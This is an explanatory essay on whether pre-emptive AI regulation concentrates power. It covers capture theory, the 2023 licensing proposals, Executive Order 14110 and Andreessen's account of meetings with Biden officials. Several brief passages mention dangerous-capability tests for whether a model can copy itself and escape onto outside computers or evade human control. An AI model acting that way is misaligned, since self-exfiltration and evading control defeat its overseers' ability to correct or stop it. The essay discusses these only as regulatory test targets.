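# Is Early AI Regulation a Power Grab? The Claim, the Replies and the Record

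## What the power-grab claim says, and the theory behind it

Pre-emptive regulation means rules that a government adopts before the harm they address has clearly occurred. Lawyers and economists also call it ex ante or precautionary regulation. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers both bans on training large models without permission and requirements to publish the results of safety tests. Many of these rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Supporters hold that some harms from frontier models could be so large or sudden that governments should not wait for them. Critics answer that early rules concentrate control in governments and in the companies already ahead, and often call them a power grab.

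Federal preemption, an unrelated idea with a similar name, means that a national law or order overrides state laws. Someone who opposes pre-emptive regulation may well favor federal preemption, since a national law can override early rules that states have adopted.

The phrase "power grab" combines two claims. The first is that officials gain control over what people may build, publish or use. The second is that incumbents, the companies already leading the market, gain protection from rivals. Either can be true without the other. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. If an agency had to approve every new model and refused the largest developers as often as the smallest, officials would gain a great deal of control and incumbents would gain nothing. A transparency rule might instead require every developer to file a long yearly report that no official could reject.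 Officials would gain little beyond information, but the cost of preparing the report could be a heavy burden for a small company.

### The argument in steps

The critics' reasoning has four steps. First, legislators cannot describe in a statute a harm that nobody has seen, so they give officials discretion, the freedom to decide a case without a fixed rule. Second, officials can abuse that discretion. Third, the companies that know most about the technology shape how officials use it. Fourth, the powers are hard to withdraw once they exist. The first two steps support the claim about the state, the third supports the claim about the market, and the fourth makes either claim more serious.

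People who want government to do more about AI often accept the first step of the argument. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that Congress cannot easily anticipate all the choices involved in building and deploying the government's own AI systems, much less set rules for them in advance. The same difficulty arises with private developers whenever somebody must judge whether a model is safe enough. It is much smaller for a duty to publish a test result or report an accident, because legislators can define that duty without knowing which harm will occur. California's two frontier AI bills are a test of how narrow such duties can be.

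The worry about discretion draws on an older argument about knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that the facts an economic planner needs are always scattered among many people, in partly contradictory fragments. One person knows that a machine stands idle, and another knows that a ship has room in its hold. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central authority, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place and quality. Prices work better, because when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economize on it without needing to know why. Hayek concluded that the people who know the circumstances should make the decisions.

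Hayek also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although choosing the experts remains a problem. Whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen looks like a scientific question of this kind. Whether a clinic or a translation bureau should use the model looks like one of Hayek's questions of time and place. His argument is therefore stronger against broad control over how people use AI than against expert testing for a few extreme hazards. With frontier models, however, a handful of companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and an official who lacks it will probably have to ask them.

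Adam Thierer, a technology-policy writer, turned the case for local experiment into a general presumption that innovators should be free to try new things. His *Permissionless Innovation* contrasted a system in which innovators need officials' approval before they release something new with one in which they are generally free to try. He identified the first approach with the precautionary principle and predicted that it would bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. In *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, published by Reason, he argued that under a strict version of the principle, governments would have banned planes, trains and cars at the outset, preventing the trial and error that later made them safer.

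The illustration suits technologies whose failures are local, since engineers can study a crash and build a better plane. Much of the disagreement over frontier AI is about whether its worst failures would leave the same room to learn. Few governments apply precaution in the strict form that Thierer described. *Does "Permissionless Innovation" Even Mean Anything?* (2017), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, conceded that the precautionary principle has many versions and is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. It identified the lack of a widely shared definition of technological harm as a deeper problem for both camps.

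Some of the most useful evidence on the abuse of discretion comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The economist Bruce Yandle was its executive director when he wrote an influential article on regulation in 1983. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* cites a finding by Roger Faith, Donald Leavens and Robert Tollison that the FTC was less likely to act against companies headquartered in the districts of the members of Congress who sat on its committees, which looks like favoritism. It also cites Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, who found that the agency's behavior followed the conservative or liberal makeup of its main committees. This result can be read more favorably, as elected representatives steering an agency the way many people would want them to.

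In Yandle's own account, not all officials are eager for discretion. He first believed that regulators meant to keep costs to society low but kept making mistakes. After he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 and began to review proposed rules, he met regulators who understood economics quite well. He came to think that they were minimizing their own burdens, including the risk of a wrong decision, the work of enforcement and the anger of legislators. Officials with those motives often prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, because such rules leave fewer decisions to get wrong. But these may be the rules that small companies find hardest to bear.

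### How companies come to shape the rules

Regulatory capture means shaping rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry. A company can pursue it by adding rules that hurt rivals or by weakening rules that would bind the company itself. The classic theory comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He began with the power to coerce, which only the state has. An industry can try to use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, suppress substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fix prices.

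Keeping rivals out is usually worth more to an industry than cash. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which refiners preferred to a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the subsidy with every newcomer to refining. He then listed cases in which regulators had limited or blocked entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since the Board's creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had cut entry into commercial banking by 60 percent through its power to insure new banks. Trucking companies filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates while the number of licensed carriers fell.

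His most detailed test concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened the railroads less) and where more of the roads had a good surface. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the railroad.

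Most of Stigler's cases involve control over entry, routes or prices, so his theory applies more directly to licensing AI developers, which would closely resemble the airline certificate, than to requiring them to publish information. Later scholars have also thought his general statement too strong, and an anniversary essay at ProMarket listed first among the article's weaknesses that he "overclaims". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, pointed out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. Stigler also observed that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market, so an exemption for small AI companies would fit his theory. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received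 3.8 percent.

Yandle added an account of how self-interested companies win public support. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, gain from a law that closes bars on Sundays because it removes their legal competition. Baptists campaign openly for the same law on moral grounds, which gives it a public justification. Both groups get what they want, and officials are content with a law that is easy to administer. Yandle had noticed something similar in Washington, where industry representatives sometimes feared that he would succeed in removing a costly rule.

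The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors limited government, applies the scheme to AI and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. It cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and 25 percent rated the benefits as high, so the advocates have a receptive audience. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another economist with long government experience, extends the scheme to deregulation and concludes that which kind of moral argument wins depends greatly on the administration in power. A campaign to remove AI rules can also have Baptists, who speak for freedom or national strength, and bootleggers.

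*AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in the journal AI & Society in August 2025, is the fullest academic statement of the worry about AI in particular. It defines capture as the use of economic or political power to turn regulations to one's own unjust enrichment, and it argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for it. A summary on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives three reasons: the subject is technically difficult, the stakes are high, and a few large companies hold much of the power. The paper also describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules could create, criticizes a few proposals for preventing capture, and concludes by calling for caution. An argument that a field is vulnerable gives regulators a reason to design rules carefully, but establishing that a particular AI rule has been captured requires examining that rule's history.

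### Why powers may outlast their reason

The last step of the argument is the ratchet: government powers tend to persist or grow after the reason for them has passed. The economic historian Robert Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, described it in five phases: normal times, expansion, maturity, retrenchment, and normal times again. Government shrinks somewhat after a crisis, but not to the size it would have reached without one. Agencies survive under new names, emergency laws stay in force, court rulings become precedents, and the public grows used to the change.

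Higgs explained the expansion by comparing policy proposals to logs jammed in a river. In ordinary times, rival proposals block one another. In a crisis, frightened people demand that the government do something, trust officials more and grant them more discretion, so the blocked proposals get through. Many of them are old. Higgs described the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, as mostly a collection of provisions that the Department of Justice had long wanted. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, has applied the argument to AI, which it names alongside climate change as a potential crisis that could feed the same process.

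Higgs's five phases are a simplified sketch, not a measured curve, and the history is mixed. Econlib's *Government Growth* reports that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion but kept some powers, such as New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. In a broader objection quoted by Econlib (2014), the economist Tyler Cowen points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet its government became one of the largest in the developed world relative to its economy. Crises are evidently not the only cause of government growth, but this leaves open whether a particular power, once created, tends to last.

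Yandle's article supplies some counterexamples. By 1983 he could point to deregulation in airlines and trucking, two of the industries from which Stigler had drawn his evidence, and to new technology that had undermined AT&T's telephone monopoly. Regulated companies sometimes lose interest in their protection when technology, population or costs change, and voters sometimes learn that a rule harms them more than it helps. Yandle still expected full deregulation to be rare, because the people who gain from a rule have usually made political sacrifices to get it and will defend it. In a field that changes as fast as AI, a rule may become obsolete sooner than in trucking, but that doesn't mean anyone will repeal it.

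### The general reply

Defenders of early regulation start from a problem that David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." He continued that by the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Meanwhile, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, people and institutions adjust their behavior around the technology, and groups with an interest in its continuation obstruct effective control.

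Both sides can cite the dilemma, critics because officials who know too little early on will write bad rules, and defenders because a government that waits may find that it can no longer act. Collingridge himself preferred corrigibility, which means choosing courses of action that people can reverse fairly easily once they discover a mistake. LawAI similarly recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal authority to respond later. Its argument assumes a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, along with deep uncertainty about what such AI could do. A critic may reject those assumptions, or accept them and still object that "legal authority to respond later" is the kind of discretion that worries him.

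Higgs's ratchet theory can also be used to argue for early regulation. Higgs's account is about crises, when the public gives officials the most trust and the widest discretion. If that is right, the most dangerous time to write AI rules is the month after a disaster, and a limited law passed calmly beforehand might leave less room for a sweeping one. Critics can answer with another point from Higgs's work, that officials in a crisis use whatever plans they already have. An existing AI agency would have plenty of them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how tightly the early law limits the agency.

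Defenders also point out that without regulation, power still rests with company executives, who decide which models to train, how carefully to test them and when to release them. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance under uncertainty, grants that the view that competition will reward safe products has some merit, but warns that delay carries its own risks. Companies can also use their position to keep rules away. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States and found that the experts' main concern was capture that produces weak regulation or none. The researchers count industry influence as capture only when private interests win at the public's expense.

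*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for such influence in published reporting. It defines 27 patterns of corporate capture and applies them to 100 articles from around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The AI Accountability Lab, which presents the work, reports 249 cases that fit the patterns. Lobbyists had strong reasons to be active at these events, and a count of cases in press articles does not measure how far companies changed the outcome. The count does suggest that AI companies and governments are in frequent enough contact for capture in either direction.

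### What a supporter's self-interest proves

Critics often note that the executives who warn about AI also run companies that might gain from regulation. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it does not show that the warnings are false. Suppose a company would endorse a licensing law whether or not its models were dangerous, because licensing would slow its rivals in both cases. Its endorsement should then not raise or lower anyone's estimate of the danger. To find out whether the danger is real, an observer has to look at test results, incidents and the judgment of people with nothing to gain.

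The same is true in Yandle's story, where the bootlegger's profit is no evidence of whether alcohol does harm. Yandle thought such coalitions succeed best when there is an overarching public concern to address, and he used alcohol as his example. Self-interest matters much more in judging the details of a rule, such as which companies it covers and who sits on the board that enforces it, than in judging the warning behind it. The same caution applies to companies and investors who profit from having no rule and say the danger is imaginary.

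### A worked example: fixed costs and exemptions

A rule can favor large companies even if no official has any discretion and nobody lobbied for it. Suppose that compliance costs every company $10 million a year, regardless of its size.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as share of revenue | Share with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
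| $20 million | 50% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the largest company would hardly notice the expense, while the smallest could probably not survive it. The exemption protects the smallest, but the company with $500 million still pays a hundred times the share that the largest pays, and it may be the rival that the largest has most reason to fear.

The exemption also creates a cliff. A company with revenue of $499 million pays nothing, but another $1 million in sales would bring it a yearly cost of $10 million. Suppose it keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit before that cost. It earns about $100 million just under the line, and once it crosses the line it needs $550 million in revenue to earn as much again. Its owners may therefore prefer to stop growing or to split the company. Legislators can soften the cliff by phasing the duties in, though this makes the law more complicated.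 They can also use a compute threshold, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, whatever the company's sales. A revenue line can also reduce safety, because if a company with $20 million in revenue can build a model as dangerous as the giant's, the exemption leaves that model uncovered.

Compliance costs are seldom entirely fixed, since a company with more products usually has more to test and report. Even so, they have weighed more heavily on small firms in other fields. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, in which rules that do good on balance can still weaken competition. Large drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones do, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led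 many smaller banks to leave the market. For digital technology, the closest measured evidence comes from European privacy law.

### Four questions for each case

The theory describes ways early regulation could concentrate power, but not how often that happens. Readers can test the claim against a particular law, order or proposal by asking four questions.

- What discretion do officials gain? A power to refuse a model is strong evidence for the claim about the state. A power to receive reports is weak evidence.
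- Who pays, and who is exempt? The answer bears on the claim about the market, and it requires a look at mid-sized challengers as well as at the smallest companies.
- Who asked for the rule, and who fought it? If incumbents wrote or sought it, capture becomes more plausible. If they spent money to defeat it, the critics have something to explain, although a company may oppose a bill in public and still bargain over its details.
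- Did the power grow, shrink or lapse? The ratchet predicts growth or persistence, so a repeal, a veto or a narrower final text counts against it.

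## The 2023 proposals to license advanced AI models

In 2023 a leading AI executive, two US senators and a group of 24 researchers all proposed licensing for the most advanced AI models. A licensing agency can refuse permission, so these proposals come closer than most AI rules to what critics mean by a power grab. Congress enacted none of them, so we can see what supporters of licensing wanted and how others responded, but not how an agency would have used the power.

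### What Sam Altman asked for

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On May 16, 2023, he testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), urged the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. The "or" leaves open how much power officials would have, because registration might only inform them that a model exists, while a license requirement would let them stop it.

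Altman's spoken answers, published by Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2023), went further. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write if they were king or queen for a day, Altman said he wanted an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

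Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the threshold for licensing should lie. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest to apply, though someone would have to move it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as helping to create novel biological agents or influencing a person's behavior or beliefs. The second example would give a regulator very wide discretion, since almost any good chatbot can influence someone's beliefs. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the day did not need a licensing agency. He had in mind future systems that approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

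Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether he worried about a few companies controlling the technology. Altman saw both benefits and dangers in having few frontier developers, and one benefit was that there would be fewer to watch. A regulator who agreed would have a reason to keep the number small, which is close to what critics fear, even if nobody intends to protect OpenAI.

### The senators' framework

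Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, announced their own plan that September. In an outline published by Blumenthal's office, they proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules meant to limit regulatory capture.

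The outline's licensing requirement was broader than Altman's proposal. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had been on sale since March, so the license would have covered existing products as well as hypothetical ones. The outline had no exemption for small companies, some of which make facial recognition software. It also left open when the body could refuse a license. An official can easily check that a company has a testing program, but someone would still have to decide whether it was good enough. The rest of the outline covered matters that need no license, including lawsuits by people whom AI systems harm and a public database of incidents.

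### The three building blocks of *Frontier AI Regulation*

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the most detailed case for licensing. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with academics and policy researchers, though not all of them endorsed every claim. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta offered researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted the trained parameters on several websites. When a model spreads that quickly, a regulator who acts only after release may be too late.

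The first building block is a set of safety standards. Companies, academics, consumer representatives and safety experts would develop them together, and governments could later make them binding. The researchers suggested that developers should assess their models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine them, match the terms of release to the risk, and keep monitoring the models after release. They admitted that no robust set of tests for these dangers existed yet. Without such tests, an agency that began licensing in 2023 would have had to rely heavily on its own judgment.

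The second is visibility, which means giving regulators enough information to understand what companies are building. Governments could encourage voluntary disclosure, require reports, audit companies and protect whistleblowers. None of these measures would let an official veto a model, but the reports could contain trade secrets that the government would have to guard.

The third block, compliance, consists of increasingly strong tools. Companies might voluntarily certify themselves, or a regulator might fine those that break the standards and publish their names. The strongest tool is licensing, which the researchers reserved for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches appear inadequate. They warned that licensing the AI systems of 2023 could impose excessive burdens.

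Regulators could require a license to release a model, much as they require drug companies to get approval before selling a medicine. They could also require one to train a model, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use new models internally first. The researchers compared this to experimental aircraft, which need special certification before test flights.

They gave three examples of how release might depend on risk. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions would face no extra limits. An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should stay off the market. A third model can help invent vaccines but might also predict which pathogens would escape them, so its developer could release it only with strong safeguards. Most people would agree about the chatbot and the pathogen designer. Officials would have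 the most discretion over models like the third, which are also likely to be commercially valuable.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated much of the power-grab argument. They acknowledged that licensing could centralize power in the licensed companies, that narrow political interests or authoritarian regimes could abuse it, and that regulators who depend on industry expertise might come to favor industry. They also warned of "regulatory creep", in which officials gradually widen the list of dangerous capabilities. Their proposed safeguards included subsidies for smaller developers, independent expertise, and waiting periods before regulators could take jobs in the industry. They did not test these safeguards, so a critic can agree with them about the risks and still doubt that the safeguards would work.

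### The objections and their best replies

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, answered the paper within days. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* argued that licensing and surveillance would probably be ineffective and could concentrate power in unsustainable ways. This argument applies even if AI is dangerous, because whoever has sole access to a model powerful enough to threaten society holds enormous power over everyone else, and a license decides who gets that access. In May, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks in the history of technology came from the people who controlled it. Howard favored open development, so that many people could study a model's dangers and work on defenses.

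Supporters of licensing can reply that training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few companies will do it with or without a license. Releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would reduce that concentration, but developers could not recall the copies if a model turned out to be dangerous. The case for open release therefore depends largely on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, which Anderljung and colleagues listed among their uncertainties. The answer may differ by hazard, since a programmer can fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but producing and distributing a new vaccine takes much longer.

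Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that licensing could work. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so governments would have to monitor data centers, and to do so more intrusively as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same path, one that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later, within reach of thousands of organizations. They concluded that licensing would delay that spread by a few years at most, and that in the meantime thousands of applications would depend on the same few models and share their security flaws.

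A few years may be worth having if governments use them well, for instance by getting the companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The falling cost also applies to a fixed level of ability, whereas the licensing threshold could rise over time to keep covering the most advanced models, which are the newest and least understood. The claims that licensing is unenforceable and that it would concentrate the market are in some tension, but both can be partly true, because a license might stop law-abiding startups while criminals and foreign laboratories carry on. That would be the worst outcome for defenders of licensing, and they have no full answer to it unless other countries cooperate.

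The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen questioned the coalition behind the proposals. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023 by a16z, the investment firm he co-founded, he applied Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. His bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation shielded them from startups and open-source competitors. He expected them to get what they wanted, whatever the Baptists, who sincerely fear AI, intended.

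Even if the executives were acting out of self-interest, their fears could still be right, and Andreessen's account leaves out people who wanted licensing for other reasons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, testified beside Altman and called for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for drugs. He also warned the senators about regulatory capture that would "keep out the little players". Andreessen's firm has its own interest in the outcome because it invests in startups, some of which would benefit if there were no rules.

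In October 2023 two AI researchers made more direct accusations. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. In a post on X, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He predicted that a few companies would control AI if the three men succeeded.

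The public statements that Ng and LeCun cited don't support an accusation about motive, because they fit a sincere worry equally well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, voiced similar fears without running an AI company, and Hinton had left Google that spring partly to speak freely. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake in the debate because it was releasing powerful open-weight models. The prediction about concentration is stronger than the accusation, since it could come true even if every executive were sincere.

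### Why licensing fits the claim so closely

Most rules let a company act until an official shows that it has broken the law, but licensing requires approval first, so an official can block a model by doing nothing.

Waiting for a license can by itself favor established companies. Suppose a review takes six months, and a startup with no other product spends $5 million a month on staff and computers. It loses $30 million before its first sale. An established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits, and it benefits from each month the startup is delayed. Reason (2023) argued that large companies can also spend more on dealing with the bureaucracy and can influence the requirements to keep newcomers out.

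Altman told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that startups and open-source projects should have room to work. A high threshold would exempt most small developers, at least at first, but not a mid-sized challenger that has just raised enough money to train a frontier model. A fixed compute threshold will also cover more developers each year as computing gets cheaper. The agency can correct this if it has the power to adjust the threshold, but then its officials decide who needs a license.

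Courts would limit some of this discretion. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of the legal risks of licensing in the United States, found that free-speech law may protect some algorithms and outputs but would not rule out regulation. Due process would require the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in a model. Companies with large legal departments can make better use of these protections.

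Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, concluded that a simple version of drug-style approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly. Such approval depends on required experiments, and without reliable tests officials would have to rely mostly on the developer's assurances. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommended incident reporting and third-party audits with government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks and verify companies' claims without a large increase in government capacity. These measures would do much of what licensing is meant to do, but they could not stop a company from releasing a model that an auditor considered dangerous.

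### Who wanted a license, and Altman's reversal

An incumbent asked for licensing, as the capture theory would predict. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed Altman's call soon afterwards. But the industry was divided. At the May hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued against a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Meta's chief AI scientist was among the loudest opponents of licensing.

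Altman had nearly reversed his position by May 8, 2025, when he testified before the Senate again, this time beside Smith, and opposed requiring government approval before companies release their models. Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away from his 2023 appearance" and reported that he urged Congress to keep doing what had worked and not to "make a silly mistake".

OpenAI's reversal on licensing counts against the simplest version of the capture theory, in which the company wanted a license requirement to keep rivals out. OpenAI faced stronger rivals in 2025 than in 2023, so a barrier to entry should have been more valuable to it. The reversal is still consistent with a more careful version of the theory. Some of the new competition came from Chinese developers and open-weight models, which an American license could not easily stop, so by then licensing might have slowed OpenAI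 more than its rivals. A company may also be pursuing its interests throughout if it welcomes regulation when regulation looks likely and resists it once the government opposes it. But if the theory can explain both OpenAI's request for licensing and the withdrawal of that request, neither is strong evidence for it.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Altman may have changed his mind about the danger, or about the risk of falling behind China, which he had already mentioned in 2023. The original request may also have been good public relations. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, Blumenthal told reporters after the hearing that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". A company risks little by praising a law that may never pass. OpenAI's support for licensing probably depended on circumstances, and its call for mandatory national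 rules in 2026 suggests that its position is still not settled. A critic would need internal documents or lobbying records from 2023 to establish that OpenAI meant to exclude competitors.

### What became of the proposals

Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, but no licensing law followed. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a separate framework in 2024, which Senator Reed's office described as federal oversight for "only the very largest and most advanced models". Hawley and Blumenthal later proposed another oversight bill, which PYMNTS described as contrary to a White House policy of minimal regulation.

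By June 2026, the emphasis in Congress had moved away from licensing. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a bipartisan discussion draft that would require frontier developers to report information and undergo third-party audits, with civil penalties for breaking key obligations.

Congress never created the licensing power, so this episode cannot confirm or refute the ratchet. The proposals' failure is evidence against the idea that a powerful company can get a licensing law simply by asking for one. In 2026 the US government began to exercise something like informal licensing without such a law, so the lack of one did not fully prevent official control.

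## Biden's 2023 executive order and the claim of a planned AI cartel

In October 2023, a month after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required the developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. A year later, the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that Biden's officials had been planning an industry of two or three companies under government control, with no room for startups. The order is public, but Andreessen's claim depends on private meetings in May 2024.

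### What developers had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. The definition covered such models even if they had safeguards.

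Each company had to describe its current and planned training runs, say who held the trained parameters, and explain how it protected both from theft. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to share only the results of tests it had already run on certain dangers, such as whether the model could copy itself.

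The order set thresholds that would apply until the Secretary defined new ones.

| What had to be reported | Initial threshold |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data center | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with fast internal networking |

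A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations and about 17 minutes to reach the biological threshold. Real clusters run well below their maximum, but the comparison shows how much lower the order set the threshold for biology.

The reporting rules gave officials no power to approve or reject a model. A company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day without breaking the rules.

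### The use of a wartime statute

Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure supplies for national defense. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, called important sections of the order a significant overreach of the president's authority. It pointed out that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply-chain and production crises. The United States had no shortage of AI models in 2023. Biden tried to tie the order to supply by giving its purpose as the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

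Defenders can reply that the Defense Production Act also lets a president gather information from industry, and that the order required little else of developers. The critics' better argument is about precedent. If a president can stretch a law about military supplies to cover safety reports, a successor might stretch it further, perhaps to keep a model off the market, without Congress having voted on either step. The order's revocation left open whether the act can be used this way.

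### What Andreessen says he heard

Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the co-founders of a16z, went to Washington in May 2024. Andreessen has since described their meetings in several interviews. That November, he told the podcast host Joe Rogan that officials had laid out a plan for "full government control" of a small number of large companies, according to the transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. He said the officials told him not to bother with startups because "there's no way that they can succeed".

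In December he repeated the story to Bari Weiss, the founder of The Free Press. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), he said the officials had told him "flat out" not to do AI startups, and he came away believing that only a couple of cooperative companies would be allowed to thrive. The Free Press' interview page, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, discloses that he and his wife were small early investors in the publication and that he had given at least $4.5 million to political groups supporting Donald Trump.

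Andreessen gave a third version in January 2025, in The New York Times' *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* (2025). In the passage that Mind Matters quotes, he said that he and Horowitz had met "very senior people in the White House" and that these officials had described an agenda for a second Biden term. Biden's 2023 order can't disprove a plan for that term, which he never served.

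The versions agree on the main point, but they leave it unclear whether the officials were making a prediction or a threat. "No way that they can succeed" could be a forecast based on the cost of training. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, quotes the Weiss interview as saying that startups were "not going to be allowed", which describes a policy. Andreessen himself described the financial barrier in early 2025, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Marc Andreessen*) that only the giant cloud companies and foreign sovereign funds could supply the billions of dollars that a leading model requires.

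### What others remember

Horowitz, who was there, supports part of the story. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he recalled telling an official that AI is math, so restricting models would amount to outlawing math. He recalled that the official answered, "Yes, we can do that," and said the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the work was still classified.

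If Horowitz remembers correctly, at least one official was willing to defend very broad control over AI research. That would be evidence against the view that the power-grab claim is pure invention. But "we can" describes what a government is able to do, and Horowitz had been asked about classification and did not mention a plan for two or three companies. He is also Andreessen's business partner, so he is not an independent witness.

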